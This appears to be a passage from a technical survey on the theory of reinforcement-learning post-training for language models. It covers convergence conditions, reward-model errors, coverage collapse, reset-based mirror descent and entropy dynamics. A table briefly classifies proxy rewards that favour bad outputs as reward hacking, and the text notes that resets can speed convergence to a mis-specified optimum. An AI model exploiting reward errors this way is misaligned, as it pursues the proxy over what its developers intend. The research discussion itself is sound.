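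### Which features guarantee success

The proof that training can fail adapts a result by Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*. They look for conditions on the features under which gradient ascent reaches the best output from every starting point, assuming that no two outputs have the same reward.

For three outputs, numbered from best to worst, two conditions suffice. Some linear function of the features must rank the outputs in the same order as the rewards do, and

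$$\langle\phi_2-\phi_3,\ \phi_1-\phi_3\rangle>0 .$$

Under the second condition, a parameter change that favours the second-best output over the worst also tends to favour the best over the worst. For cases where the ranking condition holds but this inner product is negative, Lin and colleagues construct a starting point from which training fails at every constant learning rate.

In the three-output example above, the ranking condition holds and the inner product is −0.40, so some starting points must fail. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of the best, mediocre and bad output. A short calculation with the logit formula shows that both $p_1/p_2$ and $p_1/p_3$ fall under gradient flow whenever

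$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}+0.8\,\frac{p_1}{p_3}<0.6 .$$

The left-hand side shrinks as the ratios fall, so once the inequality holds, it continues to hold. At $\theta=(-1,3)$ the probabilities are 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117, and the left-hand side is 0.13. The best output's probability never recovers from there, even though sending the second parameter to minus infinity would bring it close to one. From a uniform start, the left-hand side is 1.8. The expected reward then rises above 0.6, which rules out convergence to the mediocre output, and the policy converges to the best one. With one-hot features, the policy would converge to the best output from either start.

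Earlier theory judged features by their approximation error, the distance between the rewards and the best linear fit to them. Lin and colleagues show that this error does not predict whether training succeeds. They take four outputs with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and features $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$, for which training succeeds from every starting point. Swapping the feature vectors of the second and third outputs makes training get stuck at a reward of 8 from some starting points, although the two approximation errors are nearly equal, at 14.23 and 14.32. In another pair of examples, the rewards are exactly linear in the features, so both errors are zero, yet training can fail in one of the two.

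*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) had already proposed the ranking of the outputs as the right criterion. Lin and colleagues report a counterexample to its main condition and add the inner products to repair the argument. For more than three outputs, they require $\langle\phi_i-\phi_j,\phi_1-\phi_k\rangle$ to be non-negative, and in some cases positive, for every output $i$ that is better than both $j$ and $k$. One-hot features satisfy this condition. Nobody could check it for a language model, because the number of such triples grows with the cube of the number of outputs.

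Under these conditions, the result also holds without exact gradients. Lin and colleagues prove that training with one sampled output per step and a noisy reward converges to the best output with probability one, at any constant learning rate. With a small enough learning rate, they also obtain a $1/t$ rate, but its constant again depends on the lowest probability that the best output ever reaches, which a mediocre output can make extremely small.

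### Wrong rewards for improbable outputs

A reward model has never seen most of the outputs that a language model could produce, and it will score some of them badly wrong. Shang and colleagues prove that this hardly matters if the policy is very unlikely to produce them. Suppose that the proxy and the ground truth reward differ only on a set of outputs $\mathcal Z$, by at most $\Delta$, and that no feature vector is longer than $B$. If

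$$\pi_0(\mathcal Z)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

then the policies trained on the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance up to time $T$.

The errors have little effect because softmax multiplies each output's contribution to the gradient by its probability. An algorithm that never samples an output also cannot react to its reward, but that does not explain this result, because the theorem assumes exact gradients, which include every output.

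The proof also has to show that the probability of $\mathcal Z$ stays small. With rewards between −1 and 1, no logit moves faster than $2B^2$, so this probability grows by at most a factor of $e^{4B^2T}$. The gradients of the two objectives at the same parameters differ by at most $2B\Delta$ times the current probability of $\mathcal Z$. As the parameters of the two runs drift apart, their gradients differ further, which can amplify the difference by another factor of about $e^{6B^2T}$. Multiplying the two factors gives the coefficient of 10 in the exponent.

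The bound tightens quickly with training time. For $B=1$, $\Delta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the mis-scored outputs can have a total probability of at most $5\times10^{-7}$ if training lasts until $T=1$, and $2\times10^{-24}$ if it lasts until $T=5$. In a long enough run, an error on a single improbable output can determine the result if the proxy scores that output highest.

The condition also applies to the total probability of the whole set. Almost any text of 100 tokens is improbable by itself, but if a reward model overrates long answers in general, the outputs it scores wrongly may make up half of what the policy produces.

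### Harmful, harmless and useful errors

Based on these results, Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by how they affect the ground truth reward during training, whereas evaluations of reward models usually count every deviation from the ground truth as harmful.

Under gradient flow the average proxy reward never falls, so an output whose proxy reward is below the policy's initial average has a negative advantage throughout training, and its own term in the gradient always lowers its logit. How far below the average its reward lies makes little difference to where training ends. The exception is the output with the highest true reward, because the policy won't learn to produce it if the proxy scores it too low.

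| Output with a wrong reward | Its proxy reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Any output except the best | below the policy's initial average | harmless |
| Outputs with negligible total probability | any | harmless for a limited time |
| Mediocre output, more probable than the best | low | useful, because the policy does not stall there |
| Bad output | above that of the best output | harmful, because training can end there (reward hacking) |
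| Bad output, more probable than the best | above the initial average but below the best | harmful, because the policy stalls there |

The last row follows from swapping the proxy and ground truth rewards in the theorem on mediocre outputs. A reward model can therefore rank the best output first and still slow training by scoring a common bad answer as passable.

All these effects assume that outputs with very different rewards do not have similar features. If the mediocre output closely resembles the best one, giving it a low reward becomes harmful. Mistakenly giving a bad output a mediocre reward can also help if that output resembles the best one. Whether an error is harmful therefore depends on the combination of reward, starting policy and features.

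### Scoring reward models by the harm of their errors

Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify ranking accuracy, the share of human comparisons in which a reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. Their harm-aware version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the average score of the language model's current outputs. Computing that average requires sampling from the language model, so the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracies for different policies.

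They used RLOO to train four language models on UltraFeedback prompts: two instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, a supervised fine-tuned OLMo 2 model with one billion, and the Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion. They trained each model three times with each of 13 reward models. As a proxy for the ground truth, they used ArmoRM, a reward model they had not used for training. They then measured how well each kind of accuracy predicted the increase in ground truth reward.

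Harm-aware accuracy usually had the higher rank correlation, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible improvement. The pattern was similar on a second dataset, with another stand-in for the ground truth, and with a GPT model as judge. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, so none of these accuracies is a reliable guide for a single language model. The evidence for harm-aware accuracy is that its advantage recurred across settings.

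The researchers also tried giving less weight to comparisons between improbable answers, as their theorem on such answers suggests, but this did not help consistently. The training setting also mattered, since accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, was a much weaker predictor of the results than accuracy on examples from the training set.

### When partial credit gets in the way

A similar question arises when a program checks the outputs to assign rewards. If a prompt sets two requirements, an output that meets only one can earn either half the reward, which makes it a mediocre output, or nothing.

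Shang and colleagues tested both options on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They added the same two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to every prompt in a dataset. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. In a dataset where the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards worked well.

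However, in further experiments the model sometimes learned both instructions quickly with partial credit despite very unequal starting probabilities, even in cases where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Outputs that follow both instructions may have similar features to those that follow only the easier one, in which case the theory predicts a weaker attraction. An all-or-nothing reward also gives GRPO no signal until some sampled output meets both requirements. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing worked better when complete successes were extremely rare at first.

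### What frozen features miss

In the three-output example, training fails from some starting points because the features are fixed, so the overlap between the bad output and the other two never changes. In a real network, the features change during training. This might make the bad output less similar to the other two and prevent the failure, or it might make the best and mediocre outputs less similar to each other and cause training to fail where the linear policy would have succeeded. The further the weights move, the less reliable the initial inner products are as a guide to whether training will succeed.

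The theorems also treat one prompt at a time and leave out the KL penalty. In a language model, prompts share weights, so updates for other prompts can raise the probability of a good answer even when the gradient from its own prompt would barely change it. A single softmax over whole outputs also doesn't represent where two answers diverge. If the best and the mediocre answer share their first 50 tokens, their relative probability depends only on the tokens from the 51st onward.

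## How training can lose good outputs that the base model already had

In the stalls described so far, the starting policy rarely produced the best output. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training can also stall when the base model (the pretrained model from which training starts) produces the best output once in six attempts. In this failure, which they call coverage collapse, expected reward keeps rising while the best output becomes so rare that training would take extremely long to recover it.

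### Response coverage and repeated sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the total probability that a policy gives to the best outputs for prompt $x$. The policy's response coverage is

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac1{p(x)}\right],$$

so lower values are better and the lowest possible value is 1. Hard prompts dominate the average. If $p(x)$ is 1/2 for half of the prompts and 1/1000 for the other half, response coverage is 501.

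The definition of response coverage comes from Best-of-N sampling, which improves answers without training by drawing $N$ outputs from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The first best output appears after $1/p(x)$ draws on average, and response coverage $\mathcal C_\pi$ is the average of this number over prompts. With a fixed $N$, the chance of success is at most $Np(x)$, so a success rate of one half requires at least $1/(2p(x))$ draws. All $N$ draws fail with probability $(1-p(x))^N\le 1/(Np(x))$. Averaged over prompts, this is at most $\mathcal C_\pi/N$, so $\mathcal C_\pi/\varepsilon$ draws per prompt keep the failure rate below $\varepsilon$. For a single prompt, this is more than necessary. With $p(x)=1/6$, 26 draws bring the failure rate below 1 per cent, while the bound gives 600.

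Best-of-N has to draw many responses every time someone uses the model, whereas a trained model should need only one. Huang and colleagues look for training algorithms for which the number of steps and samples needed depends on the base model in a similar way. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward using a number of gradient steps and samples that is at most polynomial in the base model's response coverage, $1/\varepsilon$ and the complexity of the policy class.

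### Reward rises while the best output disappears

REINFORCE, which here means plain gradient ascent on expected reward, does not have this property. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and the following outputs, where $m$ is $1/\varepsilon$ rounded up:

| Output | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
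| Second-best | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| Each of $m$ bad outputs | 0 | $1/(2m)$ |

The policy is tabular, the gradients are exact, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a constant no larger than 1/5. A KL penalty towards the base model, of any strength, is allowed. Suppose that from step $T$ onward the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Then at some earlier step its response coverage was between $\tfrac17e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, although it started at 6, and

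$$T\ \ge\ \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\eta\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

Up to constants, the coverage during training is $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt\varepsilon))$, and the number of steps is at least that coverage divided by $\eta\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\eta=1/5$, coverage exceeds $10^{10}$ and training needs at least $5.7\times10^{10}$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the same formula gives a lower bound of only about one step, so the theorem is not informative at that tolerance.

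A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the best output goes. Give each output a weight proportional to its exponentiated logit, so that the weights start at 1/6, 1/3 and a total of 1/2 for the bad outputs. Leave out the KL penalty and suppose the reward gap $3\varepsilon$ is negligible, so the two good outputs have the same advantage $A$. Under gradient flow the logit of an output with weight $w$ rises at the rate $wA/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all weights. The weight itself grows at $w^2A/Z$, and its reciprocal falls at $A/Z$. This rate is the same for both outputs, so

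$$\frac1{w_1}-\frac1{w_2}=6-3=3$$

throughout training. However large the weight $w_2$ of the second-best output becomes, the weight $w_1$ of the best one cannot exceed 1/3. The bad outputs keep a total weight of about 1/2, because each of them is so improbable that its logit hardly moves.

| Weight of the second-best output | Best | Second-best | All bad outputs | Expected reward | Response coverage |
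|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (start) | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.71 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.860 | 0.086 | 0.91 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 154 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,503 |

Training raises expected reward by moving probability away from the bad outputs, and nearly all of that probability goes to whichever good output was more common at the start. The large number of bad outputs matters because if a single bad output held their whole probability of 1/2, its logit would fall quickly, and expected reward would reach 0.99 with the best output still at about 9 per cent.

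With a small but positive reward gap, the best output eventually recovers. Without a KL penalty, it starts to gain on the second-best output once the bad outputs together are only about $6\varepsilon$ times as probable as the best one. In the last rows of the table they are still about 1.5 times as probable, and only effects of order $\varepsilon$ change this multiple, so the ratio $\pi(\text{best})/\pi(\text{second-best})$ falls very far before it starts to rise. It then grows at a rate of about $6\varepsilon$ times its square. If it has fallen to one in a million and $\varepsilon=0.001$, it takes a time of about $1.7\times10^8$ to return to 1.

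Huang and colleagues use a table to rule out other explanations. Outputs in a table share no weights, so having features similar to a bad output's does not explain why the best output loses probability. Sampling noise is not the cause because the gradients are exact, and the chain effect is not the cause because there is only one decision. The earlier bound on mediocre outputs by Shang and colleagues also used a table, but it required the best output to be very improbable from the start.

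The theorem is a worst-case result. Its reward gap is always three times the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the problem changes with $\varepsilon$, and the theorem does not describe what happens when one demands ever greater accuracy on a fixed task. The stalled policy also loses very little reward. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, its reward is about 0.997. The loss is serious if the reward understates how much better the best output is, or if later training needs that output.

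The construction also needs at least three reward levels. If rewards are only 0 and 1, the total probability of the best outputs for a prompt equals its expected reward. With a tabular policy, exact gradients and small steps, expected reward never falls below its starting value, so response coverage cannot get worse. This holds even with a KL penalty towards the base model, because the penalty starts at zero and the penalised objective never decreases. This kind of coverage collapse is therefore a concern when a reward model gives graded scores, but not when a program marks answers right or wrong, unless shared weights or sampling noise cause it.

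### Why a penalty towards the base model does not help enough

A KL penalty does little to protect an output that the base model produces a sixth of the time, because the penalty averages over the current policy's outputs and is hardly affected by those the policy has stopped producing. The collapsed policy, which always gives the second-best output, has a KL divergence of $\log3\approx1.10$ from the base model. This is smaller than the divergence of the ideal policy, which always gives the best output and has $\log6\approx1.79$.

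The penalty must also be weak, because a strong one would keep the policy more than $\varepsilon$ below the best reward even after training had converged. Under a penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, the optimal odds of the best output against the second-best are $\tfrac12e^{3\varepsilon/\lambda}$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the policy must give the second-best output a probability of at most 1/3. These odds must therefore be at least about 2, so $\lambda\le3\varepsilon/\log4$.

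With a penalty this weak, the pull towards the lost output stays small. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\lambda$ takes its largest permitted value of about 0.0022, and the odds of the best output have fallen from 1/2 to 1/2000, then the penalty adds $\lambda\log1000\approx0.015$ to the best output's reward advantage of 0.003 over the second-best. This makes the advantage six times as large, but the gradient multiplies it by the best output's probability, which is now about 0.0005.

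The penalty seems to shorten the stall. Huang and colleagues prove that training without it has the bound $T\ge\tfrac{2}{315\eta}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$, which is about $4\times10^{25}$ steps at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\eta=1/5$. The bound with the penalty is 681 steps. Both are lower bounds, so their ratio doesn't measure how much the penalty helps, but only the penalty creates the pull just described.

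### Moving the reference policy

A strong penalty would stop the policy from drifting far enough to lose the best output, but it would also keep the policy far from the best reward. To avoid this trade-off, Huang and colleagues train in rounds. Each round applies a strong penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$, and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round. They call this approximate policy mirror descent, after mirror descent, an optimisation method that penalises each update for its distance from the previous point.

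The exact optimum of a round is the familiar $p^\star$ with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. If every round reached it, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Each round adds $r/\lambda$ to an output's logit, whatever its probability. A gradient step adds an amount proportional to the probability, which is how the second-best output took the lead. On the exact path the best outputs never lose probability, and the expected reward satisfies

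$$J^\star-J(\pi_t)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda\log\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}}{t},$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over all prompts and $J^\star$ its maximum. For one prompt, the proof shows that the reward still missing after a round is at most $\lambda$ times the increase in $\log p$ during that round. All these increases together cannot exceed $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the base model's probability of a best output. Since the missing reward never grows, its last value is at most the average.

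In the constructed problem with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, each reset multiplies the odds of the best output against the second-best by $e^{0.003}$, so they rise from 1/2 to 2 after 463 rounds, well under the bound of about 1,800.

By the formula for $\pi_t$, $t$ exact rounds with coefficient $\lambda$ end at the same policy as a single penalty of $\lambda/t$ towards the base model. The strong penalty in each round therefore does not prevent drift over many rounds. After 463 rounds with $\lambda=1$, the policy has drifted as far from the base model as it would under a fixed penalty of about 0.002. In RLHF, developers use the fixed reference partly to limit how far the policy exploits errors in a proxy reward. The theory measures success by the reward used in training, and if that reward is wrong about some output, resets also help the policy reach the wrong optimum.

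### How accurate each round has to be

Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors can accumulate. The central theorem of Huang and colleagues allows an error of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}^{\text{exact}})\ \le\ \frac1{64\,\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

in each of $T$ rounds, where $\pi_{t+1}^{\text{exact}}$ is the exact optimum of the round that starts from the actual policy $\pi_t$. The final policy then misses at most $\lambda\log(2\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}})/T$ of reward. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best outputs at least half of their original probability. This theorem makes no assumption about the parameterisation, except that every output keeps a positive probability.

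The factor $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}$ is needed because a policy can drop the best outputs and still have a small KL divergence from the exact optimum. If those outputs have probability $p$ under the optimum, a policy that never produces them can have an error of only $-\log(1-p)$, which is roughly $p$ when $p$ is small. The allowed error must therefore be well below $p$ to rule out such a policy.

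The factor $T^2$ comes from errors adding up over $T$ rounds. An exact round cannot lower $p$, and an error of size $k$ in KL divergence lowers $\sqrt p$ by at most $\sqrt k$, so $T$ rounds lower $\sqrt p$ by at most $T\sqrt k$. For a single prompt, the theorem's tolerance keeps this loss below one eighth of the starting value of $\sqrt p$, so the best outputs retain at least three quarters of their probability.

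This tolerance is strict. With $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}=6$, $\lambda=1$ and a target of $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem prescribes 249 rounds, each with an error of at most $6\times10^{-9}$. The guarantee on the best outputs then holds for at least 80 per cent of prompts. Reducing the allowed error by a factor of 16 would raise this share to 95 per cent.

### Steps and samples for PPO without clipping

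To work out from the theorem how much training is needed, one has to show that gradient steps can solve each round. Huang and colleagues show this for a version of PPO without clipping, which they call PPO-NoClip. In each round, it draws a batch of prompts and samples one output per prompt from $\pi_t$. It then takes many gradient steps on that batch, using PPO's probability ratio, and the resulting policy becomes the new reference.

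The proof requires a linear softmax policy and a reward that is linear in the same features, $r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_\star$. The exact optimum of a round is then the policy with parameters $\theta_t+\theta_\star/\lambda$, so exact rounds move the parameters along a straight line. In general, the policy class contains the exact optimum if and only if the reward is linear in the features, up to an additive constant for each prompt.

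The three-output example with features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ and rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 meets this condition with $\theta_\star=(-1.9,-2.3)$ and a constant of 2.9. Plain gradient flow from $\theta=(-1,3)$ still never recovers the best output, so a linear reward does not guarantee success for plain gradients, though it is enough with resets. From the same starting point with $\lambda=1$, each exact round raises the best output's logit by 0.4 relative to the mediocre one, so the two are level after 10 rounds, and the best output has a probability of 98 per cent after 20.

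Let $B$ be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of $\theta_\star$. With $\lambda=B$, a suitable learning rate and sufficiently large batches, PPO-NoClip comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward with probability at least $1-\delta$, using

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\text{ gradient steps}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\text{ samples},$$

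where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors and $d$ is the number of parameters. About $B/\varepsilon$ rounds are necessary, and each takes a number of steps inversely proportional to the allowed error, roughly $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^2/\varepsilon^2$. The product is the step count.

The strong penalty makes each round tractable because it keeps the current policy, the reference and the round's optimum close together. The objective is still non-concave, but the shortfall in reward in a round is at most a constant times the first-order improvement in the direction of the optimum. That constant includes the largest ratio between an output's probability under the optimum and under the current policy. This ratio becomes very large in a collapse, and the Łojasiewicz inequality has the same weakness. But with $\lambda=B$ the ratio never exceeds $e^4\approx55$, and no output becomes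 more than $e^8\approx3{,}000$ times as probable as under the reference.

The step count is polynomial, whereas REINFORCE's is exponential, but the proven advantage begins only at very small tolerances. In the constructed problem, $B$ is at most $\sqrt2$, so $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3/\varepsilon^3$ is about $17/\varepsilon^3$. Ignoring the factors hidden in $\tilde O$, this is smaller than the lower bound for REINFORCE at $\eta=1/5$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0025 without a KL penalty, or 0.00006 with one.

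A linear softmax policy also generalises across prompts, so a batch of sampled prompts can give a guarantee for the whole prompt distribution, including prompts that never appeared in training. For a tabular policy, $d$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs, and no realistic batch could cover that many pairs. Its $B$ can also be huge, because $\theta_\star$ lists every reward.

### Clipping and squared losses

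Huang and colleagues also analyse PPO-Lite, a clipped version in which clipping solves a different problem by limiting how much a single output with a large probability ratio can distort a batch estimate. This bounds the number of samples needed, even for nonlinear policies. The proof assumes that the policy class is finite and contains the optimum of every round, and that the inner loop finds a nearly optimal policy. The penalty determines the clipping range, with a stronger penalty requiring a narrower range. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\lambda=1$, ratios may vary between $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ and $e^2\approx7.4$. Whether clipping can preserve coverage without any penalty remains open.

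A second family of algorithms removes the non-concavity. The exact optimum of a round satisfies $\lambda\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x))=r(x,y)-b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the same for all outputs, so one can fit the left side to the right by least squares. REBEL takes two outputs for the same prompt and subtracts one's equation from the other's, which cancels $b(x)$. For a linear softmax policy, the softmax normaliser also cancels, leaving ordinary linear regression, which is a convex problem. When both outputs come from the current policy, Huang and colleagues obtain the same step count as for PPO-NoClip, and the number of samples depends only logarithmically on $d$.

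The developers of the Kimi language models instead replace $b(x)$ with the average reward. This introduces a small error, because the correct value is $\lambda\log\mathbb E[e^{r/\lambda}]$. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average is 0.5, while the correct value is 0.62 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.51 at $\lambda=10$. A stronger penalty shrinks the error but requires more rounds, and the step bound rises to $\tilde O(\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2})$.

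### Evidence that resets help

Huang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a simulation, not a language model. They use a less extreme version of the constructed problem, in which the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, the second-best has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3, and 100 bad outputs have a reward of 0. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE with a weak penalty towards the base model took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. With $\lambda\approx1.28$, it took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 with a reset every 10. The stall leaves the reward 0.2 below the maximum, so the effect does not depend on a tiny reward gap, but the speed-up is a factor of about 2.5 to 14 rather than exponential.

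The interval between resets must be longer than one gradient step. At the start of each round the policy equals the reference, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. Resetting after every step therefore amounts to running REINFORCE without a penalty, which suffers the worst collapse. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch, and recommend solving each round more thoroughly.

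Practitioners adopted resets before this theory existed. The updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method for long training runs. According to the survey, reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence from a fixed reference policy comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser's record of past gradients.

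*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that simply extending one run caused a sharp drop in validation scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. In other cases, improvement levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference suddenly rose. For both problems, resetting the reference and the optimiser together restored stability and allowed further progress. Because the two were reset at once, these runs do not show how much each reset contributed.

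These observations support only part of the argument. A KL penalty that comes to dominate the objective is too strong for how far the policy has to move, and resets relieve that. Coverage collapse, however, happens under a weak penalty, and neither the stall in ProRL nor the drop on Codeforces shows that good outputs had become rare. To test for collapse, one would have to sample many outputs per prompt throughout training and check whether the best ones were disappearing while the average reward rose. Yu and colleagues trained successfully without a KL penalty in *DAPO*, so a reference policy is not always necessary.

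Huang and colleagues treat each whole output as one action and concede that probability ratios over full responses can be large. In a text of 1,000 tokens, raising the probability of every token by 0.8 per cent multiplies the probability of the whole text by about 3,000, which is the limit in the proof for PPO-NoClip. Keeping a long output within that limit would require a much stronger penalty than a short one needs, and correspondingly more rounds.

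## What shared network weights add to the token-level picture

The theorems on coverage collapse treat a whole output as one action. The token-level table is closer to a language model, but training it at one prefix still doesn't change the policy at any other. Experiments on entropy, preference training and the output layer show how well such a table predicts the behaviour of real networks.

### Why entropy falls during training

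The entropy of a next-token distribution is $H(p)=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, which is zero when one token is certain. Suppose a training step changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_v$. Each probability then changes by $p_v$ times the difference between $\Delta z_v$ and its average under $p$. These changes sum to zero, so to first order

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_v p_v\big(\Delta z_v-\mathbb E_p[\Delta z]\big)\log p_v=-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big).$$

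Entropy falls when training mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. This holds for any softmax, including that of a network. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, then assume a token-level table, where a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,p_vA_v$:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ p_vA_v\big).$$

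They leave out the probability that generation reaches the prefix, which affects the size of the change but not its sign. With the natural gradient, the covariance contains $A_v$ instead of $p_vA_v$.

The table shows the change in entropy per unit of learning rate for an example with four tokens, which have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. One token has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

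| Rewarded token | Probability | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | −0.083 | −0.252 |
| b | 0.3 | +0.059 | +0.082 |
| c | 0.09 | +0.022 | +0.133 |
| d | 0.01 | +0.0015 | +0.037 |

Rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding any other token raises it. But rewarding a rare token has almost no effect under the plain gradient, because the update is proportional to the token's probability. Entropy therefore tends to fall if the model's most likely tokens are usually good ones. Cui and colleagues use this to explain why entropy drops rapidly at the start of training.

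They checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without PPO's probability ratio. The covariance stayed positive throughout and, like the loss of entropy, was large at first and smaller later. It was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. The curves show only similar trends, although the paper's abstract describes the match as exact. The test is also indirect, because it treats each whole answer as one action and divides its log-probability by its length.

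### Does low entropy limit accuracy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families. The tasks were mathematics and programming problems with automatically checked answers, and there was no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Validation accuracy $R$ closely followed the curve

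$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $H$ is the average next-token entropy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each model and task. According to this curve, accuracy can rise no higher than $b-a$, its value at zero entropy.

The curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Both coefficients changed smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family.

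The curve is useful for forecasting but does not establish that low entropy limits accuracy. A smooth function with two free coefficients can fit many pairs of quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together. Cui and colleagues also caution that other models and training data have shown different patterns.

Their attempts to control entropy are better evidence on cause and effect. An ordinary entropy bonus had little effect at a coefficient of 0.001, made entropy explode at 0.01, and kept it stable at 0.005 without improving accuracy over the baselines. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. The guarantees for entropy regularisation in tabular policies therefore did not carry over into better results.

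Cui and colleagues then targeted individual tokens. For each sampled token, they subtracted the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplied the two differences. The 0.02 per cent of tokens with the largest products had a mean of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Because the batch averages mix tokens from different prefixes, the product is only a rough proxy for the covariance at a single prefix.

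Clip-Cov randomly picks a few of the tokens with high products, about one in 5,000 tokens overall, and removes their gradients. KL-Cov instead penalises changes from the policy that generated the samples, but only on the tokens with the highest products. On seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8 to 36.8 per cent.

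With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than with GRPO after GRPO's entropy had levelled off, yet accuracy was also higher. This contradicts the fitted curve, in which higher entropy always means lower accuracy. The curve therefore describes training without intervention, not a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy. Cui and colleagues also found no relation between the level at which they held entropy and the resulting accuracy. Preventing a few extreme updates may help for reasons other than the entropy it preserves. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (Wang, 2026) reports gains over GRPO from a softer version of the same idea, which reduces the weight of extreme token updates without removing them.

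Entropy depends on PPO's clipping as well as on the advantages. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) proves in a simplified setting that, even if rewards are random, the lower clipping limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

Shared weights also spread the loss of entropy beyond the training data. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell even on prompts from outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts within it. In a token-level table, prompts that never appear in training would keep their original logits.

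### How training at one prefix changes another

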